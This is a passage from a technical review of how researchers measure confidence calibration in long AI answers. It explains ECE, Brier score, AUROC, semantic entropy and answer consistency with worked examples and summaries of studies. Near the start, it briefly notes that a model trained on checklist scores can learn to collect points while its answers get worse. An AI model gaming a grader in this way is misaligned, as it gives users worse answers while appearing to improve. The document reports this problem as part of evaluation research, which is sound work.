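Checklists also depend on their writers' judgement of what matters. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no explicit reason why one criterion is worth more than another and does not link its criteria to medical guidelines. It generates criteria from guidelines instead, which makes the basis for each one clearer but would be less useful for questions the guidelines don't cover. A model trained on checklist scores can also learn to collect points while its answers get worse, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries to reduce.

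Checklists can also reward models for expressing appropriate doubt. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test in which models summarise clinical evidence, gives points for stating how certain the evidence is and for explaining why when that certainty is low, and deducts points for overclaiming. Physicians are still reviewing the draft criteria.

Such criteria assess whether the wording fits the strength of the evidence, which matters to a doctor deciding how much to rely on a finding. But they do not measure calibration, because a model that wrote "the evidence is limited" in the expected places would earn the points whether 50% or 90% of the claims it described that way were true.

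## How is calibration scored when one answer makes many claims?

To score calibration, researchers split answers into claims and check them, as they do for factual precision, but they also attach a confidence to each claim. *LitCab* (2023), for example, took the confidence from the probabilities that the model had given to the words expressing the claim, and used GPT-4 to check the claim against Wikipedia. Researchers then pool the claims from many answers and compare the confidence with the verdicts.

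### Three measures on the same ten claims

Suppose a model makes ten claims, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and three claims in each group are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the claims into bins, which are groups with similar confidence. They find the gap in each bin, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and give larger bins more weight:

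- ECE = the sum over all bins of (claims in the bin / all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The claims with 0.9 confidence are 60% accurate, so their gap is 0.3. The claims with 0.6 confidence are also 60% accurate, so their gap is 0. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the confidence in each claim with the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

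- Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)²

At 0.9 confidence, a right claim adds 0.01 to the total squared error and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right claim adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total for the ten claims is 2.85, so the Brier score, which is the average per claim, is 0.285. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether right claims tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It considers every possible pair of a right claim and a wrong claim:

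- AUROC = (pairs in which the right claim has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of six right claims with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right claim has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in six, and the same confidence in twelve. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.5, which is no better than chance, while a perfect score is 1.

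A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal line where the two are equal. Points below the line indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ten claims give one point on the line, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.6). ECE is the average vertical distance from the line, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. Unlike ECE, the diagram also shows the direction of each calibration error and the confidence level at which it occurs.

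### What a perfect ECE can hide

The table shows how the three measures change if the model gives different confidence to the same ten claims, six of which are right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five claims and 0.6 for five, with three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 for all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
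| 0.9 for the six right claims and 0.3 for the four wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.042 | 1.0 |

Giving every claim a confidence of 0.6 produces a perfect ECE but doesn't show which claims are wrong. The confidence scores in the last row separate right claims from wrong ones perfectly, yet their ECE is worse than in the first two rows. A researcher who looked only at ECE would therefore choose the constant 0.6 over the scores in the last row.

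This also happens with real models. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested several ways of obtaining confidence for claims by Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. One was to ask the model to rate each claim from 0 to 10. Another was answer consistency, the share of 20 other answers that supported the claim. On the LongFact prompts, the ratings had the lower ECE (0.035 against 0.063). But answer consistency had a much higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.63) and a better Brier score (0.099 against 0.117), so it would be more useful for finding false claims.

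The Brier score ranks the four rows of the table sensibly because it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right claims from wrong ones. The first row scores 0.285. The model would score 0.24 if its confidence in every claim equalled its average accuracy. Overconfidence adds the other 0.045, because half the claims have a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy (0.5 × 0.3²).

However, the Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model whose confidence in every claim equals its average accuracy, p, scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 if 60% of the claims are right and 0.09 if 90% are. A lower Brier score on trivia than on biomedical questions could therefore mean only that the trivia was easier.

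AUROC does not measure calibration. If the model in the last row halved its confidence in every claim, AUROC would still be 1, even though the model would then give 0.45 confidence to claims that are always right. Because each measure misses something, researchers need to report all three, along with accuracy.

In the third row, the model states every claim with certainty. All its claims are in one bin with a confidence of 1, so ECE is one minus accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. In MedExpert, about 98% of the sentences were correct by the clinicians' original labels. A model that presented all of them as certain would have an excellent-looking ECE of about 0.02, but its readers would get no warning about the other 2%.

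### How bins and sample size change ECE

The example has only two levels of confidence, so the choice of bins is obvious. Real scores can take many values, so researchers have to decide how many bins to use. They often choose ten of equal width.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose all five claims with 0.6 confidence were right, but only three of the five with 0.9 confidence were. With separate bins, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.3, and ECE is 0.35. With a single bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.8, so ECE is only 0.05. Overconfidence in some claims cancels most of the underconfidence in others, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also describes.

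Narrow bins have the opposite effect. Suppose the model's ten confidence scores are all slightly different but very close to 0.6, and six of the claims are right. If each claim had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and ECE would be about 0.48 even though the model is almost perfectly calibrated.

Small samples also raise ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model will not get exactly 60% right in every small group of claims given 0.6 confidence, and ECE counts these chance differences as error. With five claims at 0.9 and five at 0.6, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.14, so the 0.15 in the example is not evidence of poor calibration. With 500 claims at each level, the average would be about 0.014.

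*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. The paper cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as many claims. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses another method, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

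Claims in the same answer often depend on one another. In the Tay-Sachs paragraph, for example, one misunderstanding about hexosamine produced two false claims. A thousand claims from 50 answers therefore provide less evidence about calibration than a thousand claims each from a different answer. Researchers can allow for this by calculating margins of error from whole answers instead of single claims.

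Confidence scores also tend to cluster on a few values, which leaves many bins nearly empty. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were right. These answers alone would account for about 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15, so its ECE gives very little information about its calibration at lower confidence.

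Wrong verdicts from a checker can distort ECE even when there are many claims. In MedExpert, GPT-5.4 found only 26% of the errors that clinicians confirmed. Suppose a model gives 0.9 confidence to each of 1,000 claims and 800 are right, so it is overconfident by 0.1. A checker that found 26% of the errors and flagged no correct claims would catch 52 of the 200 wrong claims. The model would then appear to be right 94.8% of the time, which would make it look slightly underconfident.

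### One confidence per claim or one per answer

Claim-level calibration compares the confidence in each claim with whether that claim is right. Response-level calibration compares one confidence for the whole answer with the answer's factual precision, which is 0.6 if six of its ten claims are right. The formulas for ECE and the Brier score are the same at both levels, but the response-level outcome can be any number from 0 to 1.

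Response-level calibration can help someone decide whether to use an answer at all, but it can't show which sentences to check. It can also hide the same errors as a wide bin. If the ten claims from the wide-bin example formed one answer, its average confidence would be 0.75 and its factual precision 0.8. The response-level gap would be only 0.05, but the confidence scores would mislead a reader about individual claims, because those with 0.9 confidence are much less accurate than those with 0.6.

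*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the calibration of individual claims with that of whole answers, using models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and each answer's confidence was the average of the confidence in its claims. The paper reports 45 comparisons for the three smallest models. ECE was lower for answers than for claims in 41 of them, and the Brier score was lower in all 45. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, with confidence based on answer consistency, ECE was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for answers.

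The researchers conclude that models which seem well calibrated at the response level perform poorly at the claim level. This is a good reason to measure calibration at both levels, but part of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated. If a model gives 0.6 to each of ten claims in an answer and six are right, its claim-level Brier score is 0.24. Its response-level score is 0, because the answer's confidence and the share of claims that are right are both 0.6. We can therefore learn little about the model from the gap between the two Brier scores. ECE also tends to fall at the response level, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within an answer.

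The choice of level also affects training. A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true probability of being right, so developers can use the score to reward honest confidence. But *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most such training uses short answers or one confidence per response, which doesn't reward a model for giving different confidence to different claims in a paragraph.

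### When an answer is partly right

A single confidence level for a long answer is also ambiguous. "70% confident" could mean a 70% chance that everything in the answer is right, or certainty that 70% of it is right. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single level with several statements of the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct".

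One method grades answers from 0 to 5 and converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the model grades its own answer several times without seeing a reference answer, and its confidence in each score is the share of times it gives that score. A separate grader, usually GPT-4, then estimates how good the answer is. The grader's verdict can also be spread over several scores, because people can reasonably disagree about a partly right answer.

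Suppose a model grades its answer five times and gives it 0.6 once, 0.8 three times and 1.0 once. Its confidence is 20% in a score of 0.6, 60% in 0.8 and 20% in 1.0, so it expects a score of 0.8 on average. GPT-4 gives the answer 0.6. Huang, Liu and colleagues use three measures to compare such results across a whole set of answers:

- ECE-M calculates a separate ECE for each score. Among answers to which the model gives a 60% chance of scoring 0.8, for example, 60% should really score 0.8. ECE-M is the sum over all scores of (share of answers with that score) × (ECE for that score).
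- Correlation compares the score the model expects for each answer with the grader's average score. For the example, these are 0.8 and 0.6.
- Selective F1 measures how well confidence picks out good answers. Researchers set a minimum score, such as 0.8, and a minimum confidence, such as 70%. The method would select the example, because the model sees an 80% chance of scoring at least 0.8. Precision is the share of selected answers that are good enough, recall is the share of good answers that the method selects, and F1 combines the two in the usual way.

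Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on three sets of general questions and one set of news summaries. Their results show how each measure can mislead. One simple method put almost all its confidence on the lowest score for every answer. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, this method's ECE-M was 0.282, better than four of the five other methods, but its correlation was only 0.007 and its selective F1 was 0.

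This method did well on ECE-M because no single score was very common, so giving most scores a probability of zero produced only small errors. If the real scores were spread evenly over the six grades, a method that always predicted the lowest grade would have an ECE-M of 0.28.

Selective F1 has a different weakness. It favours models that give many good answers, because even a careless selection from mostly good answers will contain few bad ones. GPT-3.5 had the highest selective F1 on ASQA, although it had the lowest correlation and the worst ECE-M of the five models.

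The researchers did not test the method on medicine, law or other specialised fields. GPT-4's grades also covered qualities such as relevance and coherence, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the claims are true. Because the method assesses each answer as a whole, a doctor can't use it to find which part of an answer is likely to be wrong.

### Turning "fairly sure" into a number

When a model expresses its confidence in words, researchers must convert phrases such as "fairly sure" into numbers before calculating ECE or the Brier score. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) used a language model to pick out the phrase and a fixed table to convert it to a probability.

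*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared two ways of converting phrases such as "likely" into probabilities. One used a survey of 123 people on social media. The other used the accuracy of answers marked with each phrase on a separate set of questions, so if answers marked "likely" were right 45% of the time, "likely" became 0.45. Probabilities based on accuracy tend to produce a low ECE almost by design, but a reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% would still be too confident in those answers.

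The number assigned to a phrase can change the score a lot. Suppose the model in the example had introduced its five 0.9 claims with "I'm fairly sure". If the table assigned this phrase 0.75 instead of 0.9, ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 without any change to the text.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured the error added by converting a sentence's wording into a confidence score in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. Crowd workers rated the confidence of sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers tested how closely different programs matched the average rating. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 183 with a simple prompt (a typical error of about 14 points) and 278 with a prompt from earlier research (about 17 points). A small model trained on human ratings had a mean squared error of 51 (about 7 points).

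Errors for different phrases can partly cancel out within a bin, but 14 points is as large as many calibration gaps that researchers want to detect. Readers also disagree more than these figures show, because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average and kept only 12,762 of 50,000.

Some conversion errors are systematic. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 phrases, and compared them with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' average for "possible" was about 51, compared with 37 for people. Apart from "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", the models generally gave higher numbers than people did. If a language model does the conversion, it will therefore rate hedged claims as more confident than a human reader would.

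The models also differed in consistency. Petridis and colleagues had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate request, turn the phrase back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than the error of about 25 from always answering 50.

Another approach is to treat each phrase as a range of probabilities. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied phrases that radiologists write in their reports, such as "likely pneumonia". They used a survey of radiologists to estimate the distribution of probabilities, from 0 to 1, that each phrase conveys. A claim marked "likely" then counts partly towards several bins, which makes ECE less sensitive to the bin boundaries. Band and colleagues avoided converting phrases to probabilities by scoring the forecasts that a reader makes after reading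 the answer.

None of these methods settles how to score a plain statement, which has no phrase to convert. If researchers treat plain statements as certain, the ECE of a text without hedges is again one minus its accuracy, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) instead puts plain statements in the middle of a three-level scale, between hedged and assertive ones. Its two raters agreed only moderately at first (0.50), but they agreed perfectly after they re-read the definitions and rescored the answers.

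### Do models hedge on what they do not know?

Comparing how well models hedge is difficult because their answers may cover different facts. One model might hedge on an unimportant date that another never mentions. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by telling every model which facts to cover. For example, they request a paragraph about HIV/AIDS that includes its time of discovery, symptoms, medical examination and possible treatments.

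UNCLE has 3,932 such requests about 1,066 subjects in five domains: people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Diseases account for 76 of the subjects and 365 of the requests. The reference answers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact also has its own short question, so the researchers can test a model's knowledge of the fact separately from its hedging in a paragraph.

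The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model each short question five times. If all five answers are wrong, they count the fact as unknown to that model. Otherwise they count it as known.
2. They ask for the paragraph and tell the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of.
3. GPT-4o compares the paragraph with the reference answers and labels each fact correct, incorrect or uncertain.

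The researchers treat each fact as either hedged or not hedged, so they use their own measures in place of ECE and AUROC.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The share of facts stated without a hedge that are correct |
| Uncertain accuracy | The share of hedged facts that the model did not know |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate | The share of unknown facts on which the model hedged |
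| Known-to-correct rate | The share of known facts that the model stated correctly |
| Expression accuracy | The share of all facts that were either known and stated correctly, or unknown and hedged |

Yang and colleagues tested ten models, all now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat, and two sizes each of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. Every model hedged on fewer than 10% of the facts outside its knowledge. In paragraph answers, GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 6.0%, and five models were below 2%. The models did much better on facts within their knowledge, stating 79% to 96% of them correctly.

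Expression accuracy can be high even when a model rarely hedges on unknown facts, because most of the facts were known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72%, although it hedged on only 1% of unknown facts. The published figures imply that it would have scored about the same without hedging.

Models can learn to hedge more, but they may then hedge on facts they know. After extra training on long answers with hedges, Llama 3 8B hedged on 40.7% of unknown facts, up from 1.1%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. Despite these large changes, expression accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%.

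UNCLE counts a fact as known if the model answers a short question about it correctly in at least one of five attempts. This definition is generous, since a model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt has a 67% chance of meeting it. The test would then usually treat a hedge as a mistake, although hedging would be the right choice. This may partly explain why uncertain accuracy was low, at 8% to 58% in paragraphs. It does not explain the lack of hedging on unknown facts, since the models had failed all five attempts at those.

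The main results combine all five domains, so they do not show whether hedging was better or worse for diseases. Many of the required facts are also simpler than the ones specialists ask about. A model that hedges properly about when a disease was discovered may not do so about how two drugs interact.

More recent results suggest that models still hedge too little when nobody asks them to. Sadi and colleagues asked five newer open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (25% against 11%), but the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording was only 0.56. These were short answers, so hedging in paragraphs could be better or worse.

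## Which measures of a model's confidence are informative in long answers?

Hedges such as "likely" have so far been a poor measure of a model's confidence. Researchers can also use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes, ask it to assess its own answer, or check whether it gives the same answer again. These measures often give different results for the same claim, and the best one seems to depend on the model and the kind of answer.

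### Five ways to obtain a confidence score

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the answer or claim | Access to the probabilities |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and take the probability it gives to "true" | One more request, and access to the probabilities |
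| Verbalised confidence | Ask the model for a number or a phrase | Only the model's text |
| Answer consistency | Sample several answers and count how many agree | Several answers and a way to match them |
| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how widely they spread | The same |

Token probabilities take the least extra computation of any measure, because the model computes them anyway. But they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model that always names the right gene for Tay-Sachs disease may still divide its probability between "HEXA", "the HEXA gene" and "mutations in HEXA".

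P(True) and verbalised confidence depend on how well the model can assess its own answer. Answer consistency and semantic entropy rely on the model's answers varying more when it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different dates when asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday. These two measures can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

### Calculating semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy and tested it on short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer ones. They give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model may name G12C in one answer and the similar KRAS G12D in the next. Suppose ten samples have three different meanings:

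| Meaning | Samples | Share (p) | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR, a different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1.0 | **0.90** |

Semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) if all ten differed. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of the correct answer would also score 2.30.

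This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

Answer consistency for KRAS G12C is 0.6 in this example, and it would still be 0.6 if the other four answers all named different proteins. Semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23, because it also depends on how the other answers are spread. However, semantic entropy describes the question rather than any one answer, so a reader who received "KRAS G12D" would see the same 0.90 as a reader who received the correct answer. It also isn't a probability, so researchers can calculate its AUROC but must convert it to a probability before calculating its ECE.

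The result depends on how the answers are grouped. A language model groups two answers together if it judges that each implies the other. In one case from the 2024 study, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made a correct answer look uncertain. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such false splits are a particular problem with short TriviaQA answers.

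### What semantic entropy achieved in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on one-sentence answers from six models in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old. The models answered 400 questions from each of five question sets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

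*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) later reported AUROC separately for the same five sources of questions, using one model:

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Entropy without grouping | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.842 | 0.678 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.758 | 0.670 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.598 |
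| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.647 |

Grouping answers by meaning raised AUROC by 0.16 on BioASQ but by at most about 0.03 on the other datasets. This may be because biomedicine has many synonyms, so the wording of answers varies more.

A paragraph needs a different procedure because a model that writes a biography twice may describe the person's family first in one version and their career first in the other. This difference in order does not indicate low confidence about either topic. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, answered each question three more times. The researchers calculated semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.

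To check the false claim that hexosamine builds up in Tay-Sachs disease, one might ask the model three times, "What substance builds up in the cells?" If it answered "GM2 ganglioside" each time, the semantic entropy of the four answers, including the original claim, would be 0.56 out of a maximum of 1.39. That seems low for a claim that all three new answers contradict. Answer consistency would give the claim a confidence of 0, because it counts only agreement with the claim. If the model instead answered "hexosamine" each time, the semantic entropy would be 0 and the false claim would look certain.

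The biographies covered 21 people and contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the researchers removed the 20% of claims that looked least reliable. They attribute most of semantic entropy's errors to badly targeted questions. This problem could be worse in medicine, where the right question may depend on the patient.

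The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 18 new answers for every claim. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the computation needed for ordinary semantic entropy by taking more samples for harder questions than for easier ones. They matched the 2024 method's AUROC with 59% of the samples.

### Long reasoning with one final answer

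*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of calibration in long responses. It has two parts and covers up to 20 open models and seven sets of science and mathematics questions.

In the first part, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers used the probability of that letter as the confidence. Instruction tuning pushed these probabilities to extremes in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not that letter was right. Rescaling can't fix this, because it can't separate answers that all have the same confidence.

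Results varied by developer among models trained to reason before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and gave extreme probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their probabilities stayed more informative. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check this.

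The second part used 685,000 long responses from 12 of the models. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and tested four measures on the same responses:

- **Verbalised confidence** failed. The models gave a few high numbers again and again, and for instruction-tuned models these had no relation to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.
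- **P(True)** failed for the same reason as the letter probabilities, with many models giving values near 1 regardless of accuracy.
- **Claim-conditioned probability**, which adjusts token probabilities for differences in wording and then multiplies them, fell towards zero. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, a 300-token response would score only 0.05.
- **Answer consistency** was well calibrated across models and question sets.

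The question format may explain part of this success. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. These judgements are easier than producing an answer, because a model that rejected every option would be perfectly consistent and right 75% of the time. But consistency also worked on the arithmetic questions, which have no options to reject.

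The more important limit is that every response ended in one checkable answer, and the researchers scored only that answer, not the claims leading to it. A response can reach the right number after a false statement about chemistry, and ten responses can give the same number while disagreeing about the chemistry. The results therefore show that consistency is informative for the conclusion of a long response, but not that it is informative for a medical paragraph in which every sentence matters.

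Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy partly because of the computation needed to apply it to individual claims. When they tried to extract claims from the scientific responses, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant ones.

### Which measures work claim by claim?

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares two forms of answer consistency with three forms of self-assessment in models from 2024. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies and WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations.

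| Source of confidence | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: AUROC | WildHallu: ECE | WildHallu: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all other answers that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| The same, ignoring answers that do not mention it | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.219 | 0.654 |
| P(True), with the claim shown alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.192 | 0.793 |
| P(True), with the context shown | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.125 | 0.835 |
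| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.798 |
| Consistency and rating combined | 0.041 | 0.852 | 0.043 | 0.883 |

Simple consistency was clearly the best single measure for biographies. On WildHallu, the model's own rating had the lowest ECE, and P(True) with context had a slightly higher AUROC than consistency.

Consistency was a much worse measure of confidence when it ignored answers that do not mention the claim. If two of 20 other answers support a claim and the remaining 18 leave it out, simple consistency gives the claim 0.1, while the version that ignores the 18 gives it 1.0. An invented detail that rarely comes up again can therefore look certain under the second version.

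Counting omissions as disagreement can give a true detail a low consistency score. If a model mentions a rare side effect in two of 20 answers, the score may be low only because the side effect is rarely worth mentioning. Specialists often want this kind of detail, so consistency might be less well calibrated on their questions than on biographies.

Combining consistency with self-assessment worked better than either alone, probably because they detect different errors. Combining two kinds of self-assessment did not help. The best method in the table takes a weighted average of the consistency and self-assessment scores, then lowers it when they disagree. For example, if consistency is 0.2, self-assessment is 0.8 and both have equal weight, the average is 0.5, and a typical setting lowers it to 0.464.

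This small correction reduced ECE on the biographies from 0.109 for the plain weighted average to 0.041. However, the researchers chose the weights using a separate set of checked claims, so anyone using the method in a specialised field would need checked claims from that field or would have to assume that the weights carry over.

Larger models were much better at rating their own claims. On biographies, the ECE of the ratings fell from 0.268 to 0.106 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and from 0.415 to 0.114 between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models. The ECE of simple consistency hardly changed with size. Farquhar and colleagues also found that P(True) improved in larger models. Poor self-assessment in small models is therefore weak evidence about how well the much stronger models of 2026 assess themselves.

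The measures also change differently through an answer. Confidence fell from beginning to end in all three forms of self-assessment. This matches the accuracy of biographies, at least in direction, since Min and colleagues found that later claims were less accurate. Consistency was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that models open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which recur in nearly every sample. High consistency at the start of an answer may therefore show only that the claims there are obvious.

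### Tests with certain answers

The claim-by-claim results for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 depend on an automatic checker, which may be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem with SALT, a set of tasks that a program can generate and mark. The main results use six tasks, including multiplying matrices, predicting the output of computer code and listing all the animals mentioned in a passage. In another task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). The correct answers to the 1,748 problems contain 54,797 separate items, such as single numbers or letters.

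Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that confidence was much better at identifying wrong lines in an answer than wrong items. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual items, where 0.5 is chance. A doctor would need confidence to identify errors at the equivalent of the item level, such as one wrong dose in an otherwise correct sentence.

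The marking method may explain some of this weakness. An item counts as correct only if it is in the right position, so a model that skips one letter of DNA can have most of the later letters marked wrong, even if it converted each one correctly. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose on all tasks. High confidence in a letter that is converted correctly but out of position is a different kind of error from high confidence in a false medical claim.

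Amit and colleagues found that measures based on token probabilities beat verbalised confidence and P(True) on both calibration and ranking. They compared these measures only with the models' own assessments, not with answer consistency, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Müller and colleagues' study, where token probabilities failed. Amit and colleagues also used problems with known answers to convert the raw scores into probabilities. The conversion that gave the lowest ECE made the ranking worse, so a researcher may have to choose between well-calibrated scores and scores that are better for finding errors.

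Reasoning created a similar conflict. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same size and design, and also asked ordinary models to work step by step. Both forms of reasoning raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but made confidence worse at ranking right items above wrong ones. ECE fell because accuracy rose, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning lowered it separately.

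The size of the loss in ranking is unclear. The main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, but the appendix gives median falls of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts and 12% for both together. Ranking may get worse because reasoning removes the errors that were easiest to recognise and leaves those that look most like correct answers. If so, a model could be safer overall even though its remaining errors are harder to find.

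SALT also shows that when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether the earlier errors were a cause, the researchers changed letters in the models' own DNA answers and had the models continue. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely to be right, but by a smaller amount. Average token probability did not fall as much as accuracy, and its ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to over 0.5 near the end. These tasks test computation and careful copying, however, so the same pattern may not hold when models recall medical facts.

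### Self-reported confidence in newer models

A small study from September 2026 found much more favourable results for verbalised confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one with a disputed answer. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

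This is the opposite of Müller and colleagues' result, perhaps because the models are newer, the answers are short, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement, while Müller and colleagues drew ten samples. The estimates are also rough, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. But all three new samples repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine cases and two of Sonnet's eight, so more samples would probably not have exposed many of these errors.

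Verbalised confidence depends on how researchers ask for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that showed readers only answers above that threshold would therefore show different answers depending on the wording.

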